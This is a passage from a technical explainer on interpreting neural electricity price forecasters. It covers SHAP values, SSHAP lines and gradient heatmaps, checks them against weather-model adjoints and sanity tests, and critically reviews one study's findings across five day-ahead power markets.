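This leaves out the flattening by the kernel, which shrinks all slopes by the same factor and cannot change their signs.

Now suppose that the outcome equals the model's prediction, perhaps with some independent noise. If the inputs are independent of one another, the covariance of xᵢ with the outcome is βᵢ × var(xᵢ), so the slope is

βᵢ² × var(xᵢ) / var(y)

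If the inputs are independent, the line can never slope downward, whether the input raises or lowers the prediction, because the coefficient appears only as a square.

In the toy forecaster without noise, the outcome has a variance of 4.6. The daytime load's covariance with the outcome is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, so its line has a slope of 3 × 2.1 / 4.6 = 1.37. The night load's covariance is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7, so its slope is −1 × 1.7 / 4.6 = −0.37. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations between the loads, with the coefficients kept at 3 and −1.

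| Correlation of the two loads | Slope, daytime load | Slope, night load |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | −0.37 |

A higher night load lowers the predicted price in every row, but the night load's line falls only when the correlation between the daytime and night loads is above 1/3. If the loads are independent, high prices tend to occur on days with a low night load, which makes a positive contribution, so the line rises. With a correlation of 0.9, high prices occur on days with a high daytime load. The night load is usually high on those days too and makes a negative contribution, so the line falls.

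An input that raises the prediction can have a falling line too. If we replace the night load in the toy forecaster with its negative, its coefficient becomes +1 and its correlation with the daytime load becomes −0.9. The predictions, SHAP values and prices don't change, so the line still has a slope of −0.37. Whether or not the model is linear, an SSHAP line is drawn only from SHAP values and outcomes, so it cannot show whether raising the input raises or lowers the prediction.

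The German network has both kinds of mismatch. A high forecast of wind and solar output for the coming day lowers the predicted price, but the line for this input rises, from strongly negative contributions at low prices to positive ones at high prices. The line for the previous day's forecast falls, even though a high value tends to raise the predicted price. Windy weather often lasts more than a day, so low prices often follow a windy day.

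Pesenti and O'Sullivan interpret the previous day's falling line as offsetting, which fits the calculation. A falling line means a group's contributions tend to fall as the price rises, so the other groups' lines must together be steeper than the total. It does not mean the group has a negative effect. Their 2026 study of 39 price zones keeps the SSHAP values but has no SSHAP lines, and they leave separate explanations for different price ranges to future work. The lines suit that purpose because they show which groups account for high or low forecasts.

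## Sensitivity: gradients and their heatmaps

An SSHAP line cannot show whether raising an input raises the forecast. A gradient measures this directly, at least for small changes. The gradient of predicted hour j with respect to input i is

gᵢⱼ = ∂fⱼ / ∂xᵢ ≈ [fⱼ(x with xᵢ raised by h) − fⱼ(x)] / h

Here h is a small number, and all the other inputs stay at today's values. In a linear model the gradient is the coefficient, so the toy forecaster's gradients are 3 and −1 on every day. In a neural network the gradients change from day to day.

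Neural network software computes exact gradients by backpropagation, which is also used in training. It applies the chain rule backwards from an output to the inputs. One backward pass gives the gradients of one predicted hour with respect to all 120 inputs, so a day's forecast from the French network takes 24 passes. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients. Their predictions are constant between splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a heatmap would be blank.

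### Units and scaling

The size of a gradient depends on the units of the input. Suppose one more gigawatt of load raises the predicted price by €0.50, and a €1 increase in yesterday's price raises it by €0.20. Load has the larger gradient, but if we measure load in megawatts, its gradient shrinks to 0.0005. A common remedy is to measure each input in standard deviations, which multiplies its gradient by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 gigawatts for load and €16 for yesterday's price, the gradients become €5 and €3.20 per standard deviation.

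Pesenti and O'Sullivan take gradients with respect to the normalised inputs and keep the predicted prices in euros or dollars. The normalisation for the French network uses the arcsinh function, which is nearly a straight line around zero and grows like a logarithm further out. If u is a centred and scaled input and the network receives z = arcsinh(u), then

∂f/∂u = (∂f/∂z) / √(1 + u²)

The two gradients are equal at u = 0, but at u = 3 the gradient with respect to u is less than a third of the normalised gradient. The same colour can therefore represent a much smaller effect per gigawatt on a day of extreme load. The conversion never changes the sign, so a heatmap of normalised gradients is more reliable for judging the direction of an effect than its size.

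### Laying out the heatmap

The French network has 2,880 gradients per day, one for each SHAP value. Its inputs are five kinds of hourly data: prices from one day and from three days before delivery, the load forecast for the delivery day, and the generation forecasts for that day and the day before. Pesenti and O'Sullivan give each kind its own 24 × 24 grid, with the input hour on the horizontal axis and the predicted hour on the vertical axis. They compute the gradients for every day in the training data and colour each cell by its average.

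Three patterns recur in these tables. The simplest way to learn them is to imagine forecasters that would produce each one.

| Pattern | A forecaster that produces it | Example from the German network |
|---|---|---|
| Column | Every hour tomorrow costs what 11 pm cost yesterday | Yesterday's 11 pm price influences predictions from midnight to 5 pm |
| Diagonal | Each hour tomorrow costs what the same hour cost yesterday | The wind and solar forecast for an hour lowers the price for that hour |
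| Horizontal band | 6 pm tomorrow costs the average of yesterday's 4, 5, 6 and 7 pm prices | The same four prices get about equal weight in predicting 6 pm |

The German column and band come from a heatmap of absolute SHAP values with the same layout. The diagonal appears in the gradients too. A column means one input hour matters for many predicted hours, while a band means one predicted hour depends on many input hours.

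All three imaginary forecasters would add €1 to their prediction for 6 pm if every price yesterday had been €1 higher. This is because the gradients in a row add up to the effect of raising all 24 inputs by one unit, provided the inputs are in the same units. The row sum is often more reliable than the position of the brightest cell, which can change with retraining, just as the order of beeswarm rows can.

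### Strong effects behind a pale cell

Average SHAP heatmaps need absolute values, as importance does, because signed contributions would largely cancel. A linear model's gradients are the same every day, so their average can keep its sign and show the direction of the effect.

In a nonlinear model, gradients can also cancel when averaged. The temperature forecaster from earlier has gradients from −3.6 to +2.4 gigawatts per degree on its six days. Their average is −0.6, but their average absolute value is 1.8. With temperatures spread evenly around 18°, the average would be exactly zero. A pale cell in a heatmap of average gradients can therefore mean either that an input has no effect on the forecast or that it has strong effects in both directions.

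A second heatmap beside the first can separate these cases by showing the standard deviation of each gradient, which is about 2.05 in the temperature example. The share of days with a positive gradient would also work well. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) uses a related measure, the absolute size of the gradient of a weather model's error, averaged over several years.

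Some researchers instead hide the cells whose average could be due to chance. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They averaged gradients over 11 El Niño events and kept only the map points where the average differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. They also left out each event in turn to check that no single strong El Niño had produced the pattern.

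Such a mask is useful with 11 events, but it doesn't replace a measure of spread. If the temperature forecaster's gradients came from 1,460 independent days, the average of −0.6 would be eleven standard errors from zero. The mask would keep the cell and show it as negative, even though the effect is positive on a third of the days. A mask also hides cells whose strong positive and negative effects cancel out. If the true averages were zero in all 2,880 cells of a grid, about 144 cells would still pass a 5% test by chance.

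### Inputs that move together

The main weakness of a gradient is that it measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, whereas hourly loads tend to rise and fall together. In the toy forecaster, the night load has a gradient of −1, but if both loads rise by one unit, the predicted price rises by 3 − 1 = 2. A trader who saw only the −1 might expect a lower price after a night of heavy demand, although the forecaster will usually predict a higher one.

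The remedy is to choose a realistic joint change first. If dᵢ is the amount by which input i moves, then

effect of the joint change on hour j = Σ dᵢ × gᵢⱼ

With a correlation of 0.9, when night load is one unit higher, daytime load is on average 0.9 units higher. The joint gradient is then 0.9 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = +1.7 per unit of night load. This equals the conditional expectation of the price in the earlier SHAP calculation for a night load of 1, because both combine the model's coefficients with the correlation in the data. The joint gradient has the advantage that the analyst has to state the correlation explicitly, as a list of changes. Both +1.7 and −1 are worth reporting, since −1 describes the model's response when the usual pattern breaks, for example when a mild day follows a cold night.

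For the 24 load inputs of the French network, the joint change could be the average difference between cold and mild weekdays, or the difference between two actual days. Anyone who uses normalised gradients must first convert these differences to normalised units. Software can then compute the effect on all 24 predicted hours in one pass, as a Jacobian-vector product. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) describes this calculation for GraphDOP, a network that forecasts weather directly from observations.

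Earth scientists have good reason to change inputs together, because air pressure, wind and temperature constrain one another. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) suggests changing groups of physically linked variables. In the El Niño study, Chen and colleagues changed sea temperature and wind stress together, following patterns from past events. The change in the network's output closely matched the sum of each gradient times the change in its input, so the gradients remained a good guide to this network for changes of realistic size.

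### Saturation and larger changes

An input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero if the model's output has levelled off, which is called saturation. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a wind turbine's output rises in a straight line with wind speed until it reaches 100% at 12 metres per second, then stays flat. At 15 metres per second, the gradient is zero, but if the average prediction is 40%, wind speed has a SHAP value of +60 percentage points. Both numbers are right, because slightly more wind would add nothing, but the wind is still the reason the predicted output is high.

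The invented electricity auction has the same property. At a demand of 55 gigawatts, a small change has no effect on the price, but ten more gigawatts raise it from €15 to €80. A network would probably learn a smoother curve, but its gradient at 55 gigawatts could still miss most of the rise.

Running the forecaster again with larger changes to the input shows how far a gradient holds. At 6°, the temperature forecaster has a gradient of −2.4 gigawatts per degree. Warming by one degree lowers the predicted load by 2.3 gigawatts, close to what the gradient implies. Warming by 12 degrees lowers it by 14.4 gigawatts, half of what the gradient implies, and warming by 24 degrees leaves it the same as at 6°. For an electricity forecaster, sensible step sizes would be a typical day-to-day change and the change from an ordinary day to an extreme one.

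### Noisy gradients

A low forecast error puts little restraint on gradients, as a simple function shows:

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

Suppose a model's prediction for an input x is x + 0.01 × sin(1000x). The sine term hardly affects accuracy because it never shifts the prediction by more than 0.01. But it makes the gradient 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and +11. Raising x by a whole unit increases the prediction by between 0.98 and 1.02, so here the effect of a larger step is a more useful measure of sensitivity than the gradient.

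Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, list noise as a known problem of gradient methods. They also note that heatmaps of time series often show very relevant hours next to irrelevant ones, which even experts find hard to interpret. A common way to reduce the noise is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the inputs many times and averages the resulting gradients.

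In the 2026 poster *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*, Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues mapped how the rain predicted by a French regional weather model responds to wind, on a grid with points 2.5 kilometres apart. The gradients fluctuated sharply between neighbouring points and spread over a wider area as the forecast went from one step ahead to five. SmoothGrad blurred the maps without recovering a physical structure. The researchers add that random noise can make a real atmosphere physically impossible, for instance by violating conservation of mass.

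Summarising each map as an ellipse that covers most of the gradient's weight gave a clearer result. For rain in Paris, the ellipse for wind at an altitude of about 10 kilometres had nearly four times the area of the one for surface wind. This fits with weather features extending over wider areas high in the atmosphere.

The electricity heatmaps have two advantages over these weather maps. Four of the five networks use softplus, a smooth function, in their middle layers, and averaging over several years of real days removes much of the noise without creating impossible inputs. Neither advantage helps someone who needs the gradients for one particular day, who should check them against the effects of larger changes to the inputs.

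### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Image recognition researchers call a picture of gradients a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular variants looked convincing but hardly depended on what the model had learned. The paper proposed two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and redraws the map. The second retrains the model on data with shuffled labels. If the map barely changes, it is useless for finding faults in the model.

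*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, lists guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients on their way back through the network, among the methods that failed. Plain gradients have done better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unaltered responded to the random weights.

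Later work made the failures look less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the random-weights test can depend on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

A plain gradient heatmap of a price forecaster should pass the random-weights test easily. In a linear model the gradients are the weights, so new weights must give a new heatmap. Passing shows that the heatmap depends on the model, but a network that had learned the wrong sign for wind would pass too. The shuffling test could be more informative. It involves assigning each day's 24 prices to a randomly chosen other day, retraining the network and redrawing the heatmap. Any pattern that remained could not have come from the relation between that day's inputs and its prices.

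### Gradients of weather models against physics

Meteorologists can also compare a network's gradient maps with maps from an independent source. Physics-based weather models have long had adjoint models, separate programs that trace the effect of small changes backwards through the equations. An adjoint gives the same kind of quantity as backpropagation through a network.

The first prominent comparison was encouraging. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) examines how the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay during Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in February 2010, depended on the weather 36 hours earlier. The AI model's gradients had very similar structures to the adjoint's, and both highlighted the same narrow band of moist air. The comparison covered only one storm. The maps also use different colour scales to bring out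 their spatial structures, according to a summary by the lead author's institute (CW3E, 2025), so the visual match concerns the gradients' pattern more than their size.

Two other AI weather models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, did worse when Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) examined them in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. According to Higgs and colleagues' summary of the results, GraphCast's gradients lacked the expected structure upwind and overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with learned parts, had noisy gradients across its vertical levels.

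Comparisons between different weather models can't show whether the training or some other difference caused the mismatch. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by simulating a fluid heated from below and training four networks on the same 50 simulations. On 20 new runs, they then compared each network's gradients with those from an adjoint of the same simulation. The quantity to predict was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead.

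| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average error of the gradients | Average similarity of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | 0.3 |

The similarity is 1 when the patterns match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The error is the size of the difference between the two maps divided by the size of the adjoint's map, so a blank map would score 1. By this measure, three of the four networks did worse than a blank map, although all four forecast the fluid well. The second-best forecaster's gradients were no better than the worst forecaster's. Larger changes to the starting state gave the same ranking, so fine ripples alone do not explain the poor gradients.

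Higgs and colleagues found a similar gap in a much simpler system. Their network, trained on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, explained 99.99% of the variance in new data. Its gradients tended to agree least with the exact ones in the calm regions, where its forecasts were best. Small errors die out or grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong gradients and still predict well. In the unstable regions, wrong gradients soon lead to forecast errors, which give training more to correct.

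An electricity market has no adjoint to check a price forecaster's heatmap against. El Niño also lacks a trusted reference, so Chen and colleagues checked whether their heatmaps were stable across events, agreed with the network's response to larger changes, and were consistent with known climate mechanisms. The first two checks compare the network only with itself. Only the third uses outside knowledge, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistency, not direct validation.

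### SHAP values that use gradients

Some methods use gradients to estimate SHAP values, and their heatmaps look much like gradient heatmaps. GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, computes

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at a random point between x′ and x

where x is today's case and x′ is a background case. The first factor turns a sensitivity into a contribution. In a linear model the result is the familiar βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Because the method also samples gradients between the two cases, it gives the wind credit in the saturated turbine example, where today's gradient is zero.

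In *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, Southam, Fan and Li (2026) applied the method to wind power at sites in four US states. Their network receives 48 hours of history and predicts the next 24. They used 5,000 background cases and explained 300 forecasts, then drew two heatmaps of absolute values, one by hour of history and one by predicted hour. The most recent hour dominated for nearly every input. The latest power output mattered mainly for the first seven predicted hours, after which site identity became the most important input.

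It makes sense that recent output stops being useful after a few hours, but the result for site identity is doubtful. Each site has an arbitrary number, which the network converts to a learned vector, and the number itself has no gradient. Southam and colleagues got round this by summing the gradients for the vector's components. If the software then multiplied that sum by the difference between two site numbers, as the formula suggests, the attribution would depend on the numbering. This would fit the published values, which are high for sites 0 and 10, at the ends of the numbering, and low for sites 4, 5 and 6. Renumbering the sites and repeating the analysis would show whether the numbering affects the result.

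### Recovering planted signals

One can use artificial data to check whether a heatmap highlights the right hours. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats each input at each past time step as a separate player in Shapley's game. Like SAGE, it credits inputs for reducing the error, but it does so separately for each forecast step. Averaging the absolute values gives one profile over past time steps and another over forecast steps.

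In the first test of TempShap, one of eight inputs mattered only at steps 8 to 11 of a 24-step history, and another only at steps 16 to 19. TempShap put the centres of these ranges at 9.7 and 17.0, compared with true values of 9.5 and 17.5, and ranked the two inputs above the other six. In a second test, an input's influence shrank by 15% with each further forecast step, and the profile followed the decline.

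A third check used linear forecasters trained on real weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. When the researchers applied the method to predictions instead of errors, its estimates exactly matched the SHAP values given by the formula for a linear model.

TempShap also handled duplicated information better than removing one input at a time. When two inputs were noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98, removing them one at a time credited the pair with 50% of its joint value, because the remaining copy still supplied the signal. TempShap credited the pair with 104%. Zhao and colleagues also did 27 runs on real data, replacing inputs with their averages in order of rank. In 26 of them, following TempShap's ranking worsened the forecast more than following the one-at-a-time ranking. This advantage disappeared when they used replacement values that were consistent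 with the remaining inputs.

The planted signals were easier to locate than those in a price series would be, because Zhao and colleagues generated each time step independently. Only the planted steps contained the information, whereas neighbouring hourly prices contain largely the same information. On the real datasets, most profiles were nearly flat across the 24 past steps, and no type of network consistently relied most on recent data.

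## A full check on five electricity markets

Pesenti and O'Sullivan used beeswarm plots, SSHAP lines and heatmaps together on five networks, each trained to forecast prices in a different day-ahead market. Many of their findings fit the merit order. Others look odd, and the displays cannot show whether an odd sign comes from the market or from how training divides weight among correlated inputs. In most of these cases, retraining the network with slightly different inputs would help tell which.

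### Five networks and their errors

The five markets are Germany, France, Belgium, Nord Pool and ComEd. For Nord Pool, the network forecasts the Nordic system price, a theoretical price for the whole region that ignores the limits of the power lines. ComEd, in northern Illinois, is one zone of PJM, a US market that covers 13 states. The hourly data come from an open benchmark and run from September 2012 to September 2016, except that the Nord Pool and ComEd data start in January 2013. Each dataset contains past prices and two kinds of day-ahead forecast, such as load and wind power.

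Each network has two hidden layers and 24 outputs. The design allows up to 241 inputs, but an automatic search decides which kinds of data to keep, and the five networks use between 120 and 217. *Leveraging Asynchronous Cross-border Market Data for Improved Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Mascarenhas, De Blauwe and colleagues, 2025) explains this search for the same type of network. The French network, for example, receives prices from one and three days before delivery but not from two days before. The plots cannot show an input that the search dropped, however much it matters in the market.

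The benchmark's tests retrain the network for each day on the previous four years of data and measure its error on two years of later data. Pesenti and O'Sullivan instead train one network per market and explain its forecasts on its training data, so the errors below are lower than a user should expect on new days.

| Market | Inputs | Average error per MWh | Error relative to a naive forecast | Root mean squared error per MWh |
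|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 217 | €2.47 | 29% | €3.83 |
| France | 120 | €3.32 | 41% | €5.31 |
| Belgium | 121 | €5.29 | 55% | €11.59 |
| Nord Pool | 144 | €1.23 | 36% | €2.37 |
| ComEd | 120 | $3.01 | 39% | $9.76 |

The naive forecast repeats past prices hour for hour. The error measure in the last column gives more weight to large misses. If errors followed a normal distribution, it would be about 1.25 times the average error, but it is 2.2 times in Belgium and 3.2 times in ComEd. The networks for these two markets miss some prices by a wide margin, even on their training data.

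### The latest price leads

In all five markets, the most important input is the last price available from the previous day. Traders know this price when they bid for the next day because the auction held a day earlier fixed it. It covers the hour starting at 11 pm in the four European markets and at 10 pm in ComEd. The ComEd hour is earlier because the dataset uses Illinois time, while PJM runs on Eastern time, which is an hour ahead.

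The Illinois result supports the explanation that the networks rely most on recent information. Illinois is the only market where the last price falls at 10 pm, and the leading input there is the 10 pm price. If something particular to the hour from 11 pm made its price useful, we would not expect this shift. An accident of training is also unlikely, since five separately trained networks show the same pattern.

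The heatmaps also show that the last price matters most for the early hours of the next day, and less and less for later ones. For late-evening predictions, the networks rely more on the price for the same hour of the previous day. For the price at 9 am, the Belgian network relies more on the previous day's 11 pm price than on that day's 9 am price, whereas a person forecasting by hand would probably match hours throughout the day. In Nord Pool, the four prices from 8 pm onwards influence predictions for all 24 hours, and seven of the ten rows in the beeswarm plot are prices.

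In the German beeswarm plot, high forecasts depend most on a high price at 5 pm the day before, while low forecasts depend more on a low price at 11 pm. An average would hide this difference. The German network also uses prices from a week earlier, which from 6 am onwards matter more than prices from two or three days earlier. This makes sense because demand follows a weekly pattern.

### Wind and sun in Germany

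The German gradient heatmap for wind and solar forecasts has a negative diagonal and comes closest to what an expert would have expected. The effect is strongest from 8 am onwards. Neighbouring hours also have some influence, which Pesenti and O'Sullivan suggest may be a way of averaging out errors in the weather forecasts.

The plot of each group's importance by predicted hour also looks plausible. The most important group is the previous day's prices overnight and from 4 pm to 8 pm, load from 7 am to 9 am as demand rises, and wind and solar forecasts from 10 am to 4 pm. The SSHAP lines show that wind and solar forecasts matter most when prices are negative.

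Pesenti and O'Sullivan contrast Germany, where renewable power strongly influences the price, with four markets they describe as more "load-driven". For three of these, the contrast follows from the choice of inputs. The French, Belgian and ComEd networks receive no wind or solar forecasts, so the analysis could not have found that renewables drive prices there. Nord Pool is the only fair comparison, because its network does receive wind forecasts. It makes little use of them, which is plausible for a region that got half its electricity from hydropower and a third from nuclear plants.

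The previous day's wind and solar forecast usually offsets the effect of the current one on the predicted price, and putting both in one group lowers their combined importance by around €2 per megawatt-hour. On 7 December 2015, however, the forecast was low after a high one the day before. Both pushed the predicted price up, and the prediction peaked at €60 at 6 pm.

### Ramps, or a correction to the previous price

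Nord Pool's load forecasts show the same pattern. The SSHAP values for the day's load and the previous day's load have a correlation of −92%, but the SHAP values for matching hours have a correlation of only −16%. Pesenti and O'Sullivan infer that different hours of the two days offset each other and that the network "is learning complex temporal dynamics". They call this a ramp-up effect, in which load raises the price most when the previous day's load was low.

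The jump from −16% to −92% does not require complex dynamics. Suppose each hour's SHAP value is the sum of a part common to all 24 hours of its day and an independent part with 5.25 times the variance, and that the common parts of the two days are equal and opposite. Matching hours then have a correlation of −1 / (1 + 5.25) = −16%. Summing over a day multiplies the variance of the common part by 24², or 576, but that of the independent parts by only 24, so the correlation between the two sums is −576 / (576 + 24 × 5.25) = −82%. A table of correlations between every hour of one day and every hour of the other would show whether particular pairs offset each other.

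The ramp-up effect also has a simpler rival. Suppose the price is a slowly changing base, set by fuel costs and plant outages, plus c times the load. Subtracting c times the previous day's load from the previous day's price gives the base, so a good forecast is

forecast = previous price + c × load − c × previous load

The previous day's load gets a negative coefficient because the price on a day of heavy demand overstates the base. For wind and solar power, c is negative, so the previous day's output gets a positive coefficient, as in the German network. A forecaster could learn both signs in a market where ramping up costs nothing.

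Retraining the Nord Pool network without past prices could distinguish the two explanations. If the network uses the previous day's load only to correct the previous day's price, the negative gradients should mostly disappear. If a rise in load from one day to the next itself raises prices, the negative gradients should remain.

### Early-morning load

The beeswarm plot for France includes the load forecasts for midnight and 10 pm, with opposite colour patterns. The gradient heatmap shows that this contrast extends to other hours. For predictions after 5 am, the average gradient is negative for every load input before 5 am and positive for most later ones. In Belgium, where the network uses French load forecasts, almost all the gradients before 5 am are also negative. ComEd has the same pattern for PJM's load before 6 am.

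Pesenti and O'Sullivan therefore split each load forecast into an early and a late group. The table gives the average contributions they report for hours with high actual prices.

| Group | France, at about €80 | ComEd, at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's prices | +€15 | +$33 |
| Load, later hours (PJM load in ComEd) | +€20 | +$96 |
| Load, early hours (PJM load in ComEd) | −€11 | −$58 |
| Previous day's load (PJM load in ComEd) | Not an input | −$40 |
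| ComEd zone's own load, both days | Not an input | +$21 |
| Generation forecasts, both days | About 0 | Not an input |
| Total | +€24 | +$52 |

In ComEd, PJM's later load is the largest group, but the three PJM load groups together contribute −$2. The previous day's prices and ComEd's own load account for the rest of the total. In France, an actual price of €80 is €42 above the average, but the contributions add up to only €24 (prices from three days earlier add very little). Based on the slope of 0.8 worked out earlier for the French lines, smoothing and ordinary forecast error would lower the total from €42 to about €34. The remaining gap suggests that the network underpredicts high prices by more than usual, so its SHAP values leave part of those prices unexplained.

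The offsetting depends on the usual daily pattern of load. If load is unusually low before 5 am and unusually high afterwards, both groups push the French price forecast up, and the combined rise can be large. So it matters whether the negative gradients reflect how the market works.

Pesenti and O'Sullivan suggest inflexible nuclear plants as the explanation, which is plausible for France. Belgium adds little independent support, because its forecasting model uses French load forecasts to predict a price closely tied to the French one.

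The same signs could arise if the network uses load to correct the previous price. The French network relies most on the previous day's 11 pm price, but it does not receive that day's load. The load just after midnight is the closest substitute, so it would get a negative gradient. This would also explain why the load at 3 am hardly affects the predicted price at 3 am, which Pesenti and O'Sullivan find surprising. The early-morning load would raise that prediction as a measure of current demand and lower it as a substitute for the previous evening's demand, and the two effects would largely cancel.

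The evidence from the other networks is mixed. ComEd's network does receive the previous day's PJM load, and its gradients are negative from 5 pm that day until 6 am on the day of delivery. These are the hours around the last available price, where the correction should produce negative gradients. But in the German network, a high load at 11 pm the day before delivery goes with higher predicted prices, the opposite of what the correction should produce.

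A first test would be to add the previous day's load to the French network and retrain it. If the network is correcting the previous price, the negative gradients should shift from the early morning to the evening before. If inflexible plants are responsible, the gradients should stay in the early morning and be weaker on days when many reactors are out of service. Repeating the training from different random starting weights would check for a third possibility, that the network has divided its weight arbitrarily among similar hours. That seems the least likely explanation, because arbitrary weights would tend to give scattered signs instead of a solid block of negative gradients.

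### More generation, higher prices

In four of the five generation rows in the French beeswarm plot, high generation goes with a higher predicted price, and most of the gradients for the day's generation forecast are also positive. Pesenti and O'Sullivan call this counterintuitive, since more supply should lower the price, but do not explain it.

Total generation is an ambiguous input, however, because plants produce more when demand rises. If French generation rises while load stays the same, most of the extra electricity is exported. France may be exporting because it has cheap power to spare, which suggests a low price, or because its neighbours are short of power, which suggests a high one. A single total also mixes plants that run because prices are high with plants that keep prices low. Pesenti and O'Sullivan's 2026 study, which separates generation by type, fits this account. Among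 the inputs that mattered, the average correlation between an input's value and its contribution was +84% for gas-fired generation and −47% for nuclear.

The sign of French generation's effect also varies between models. In the Belgian network's beeswarm plot, high French generation goes with lower predicted prices. Mascarenhas and Kazmi (2022), in *Is your forecaster smarter than an energy engineer*, examined a linear model of Belgian prices and expected negative coefficients for French generation, because more imports should make electricity cheaper in Belgium, but in 2021 the coefficients were not negative. They warn that correlations between inputs limit such interpretations, and French load and generation are a clear example of correlated inputs.

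A good test would be to replace the total with separate forecasts for nuclear, hydro, gas and renewable generation. If nuclear and renewable generation then had negative gradients and gas had positive ones, the ambiguous total would explain the odd sign. If the signs changed each time the network was retrained, correlation between the inputs would be the more likely cause.

### The ComEd anomalies

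ComEd's network raises its forecast when the previous day's evening prices are high, but lowers it when that day's 4 pm price is high. The beeswarm plot and the gradient heatmap both show this, which rules out a misreading of the colours. Pesenti and O'Sullivan call it surprising and do not explain it. The network may be using the gap between the 4 pm and evening prices as a sign of how steeply prices climb, or training may have given one of several similar hours a negative weight by chance. If the network is retrained, a real pattern should stay at 4 pm, while a chance one could move to 3 pm or disappear. Raising all the afternoon and evening prices together would also help, because their combined effect could be sensible even if one hour's gradient is not.

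ComEd's SHAP values of a few hundred dollars are harder to explain. They must be rare, because the average for the most important input is so low that values of $300 or more could make up at most 0.8% of its cases. Pesenti and O'Sullivan consider them abnormal even for such a volatile market, and leave how the network produces them to future work. Their 2026 study covers only European markets, so it leaves out ComEd.

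One possible explanation is that the network is set to predict the price on an arcsinh scale, whose inverse, sinh, grows exponentially. If the scale is centred on $30 and has a unit of $10, an output of 3 means $130, 4 means $303 and 5 means $772. If one of the hybrid inputs used to estimate SHAP values pushes the output slightly too high, the price in dollars can be enormous.

Pesenti and O'Sullivan report no such extremes for Belgium's network, which uses the same output scale, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation. ComEd's network also has a dropout rate of only 0.8%, compared with 15% to 46% for the others. Dropout switches off random units during training to make a network less likely to fit noise.

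Several checks could narrow down the cause:

- Recording the predictions for the hybrid inputs would show whether they run to thousands of dollars.
- Repeating the SHAP calculation with new random draws would show whether the extreme values are sampling noise.
- Computing the SHAP values on the arcsinh scale would show how much of their size comes from the conversion to dollars.
- Retraining with more dropout would show whether the network had fitted a few price spikes too closely.

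Pesenti and O'Sullivan also measure each network's nonlinearity by the average standard deviation of its gradients, which would be zero for a linear model. ComEd has the highest value, 1.82, compared with 0.64 for France and 0.10 for Nord Pool. They treat the measure as a sign of market complexity, but gradients in dollars or euros are larger where prices vary more. Dividing by each market's price standard deviation reduces the ratio between ComEd and Nord Pool from 18 to less than 8. The networks also differ in dropout and input scaling, so part of the remaining difference may come from the networks rather than the markets.

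### A conflicting ranking for Nord Pool

An earlier study of Nord Pool, *Bridging accuracy and explainability in electricity price forecasting* (Mascarenhas, Amelin and Kazmi, 2024), reached a very different result. According to Pesenti and O'Sullivan, the study applied Kernel SHAP to a deep neural network and found that prices from three days earlier were the network's most important inputs. Pesenti and O'Sullivan call such conclusions "very non-intuitive" but do not investigate the cause.

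The two studies started from the same open benchmark, but their inputs differ, so they can't be compared directly. The 2025 network for Nord Pool receives prices from one and two days before delivery but not from three days before, so those prices could not have ranked first. The earlier study also added inputs to the benchmark data, and an added input can replace a similar one. For example, *Day-ahead electricity price prediction applying hybrid models of LSTM-based deep learning methods* (2021) compares methods of choosing inputs to forecast the Nordic system price. Two of the methods discarded the system price's own past value, which forecasters commonly use.

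Differences in training could also matter, since two networks could weight the correlated prices of nearby days differently. Or the ranking could correctly describe a network that had learned something strange. *Interpretability and Accuracy in Electricity Price Forecasting*, a master's thesis from KTH in Stockholm, examines a deep network and a linear model in Nord Pool and Belgium and concludes that the models behave in ways "inconsistent with reality" in both markets.

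The choice of SHAP method is a less likely cause. Kernel SHAP and the sampling method normally both estimate marginal values, so they should agree if they use the same background data and enough samples. But with more than a hundred inputs, too few samples could leave enough noise to change the order, and so could grouping the hours differently.

Other studies mostly find that recent prices matter more. *Short-term Electricity Price Forecasting Using Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2023) also applies SHAP to Nord Pool, and ranks the most recent price first and the one before it second. In 2024, Mascarenhas and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the conflicting study, analysed linear models for Belgium and a Swedish price zone. The previous day's prices were among the five most important groups in both markets, but prices from three days earlier were not in the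 top five for either market.

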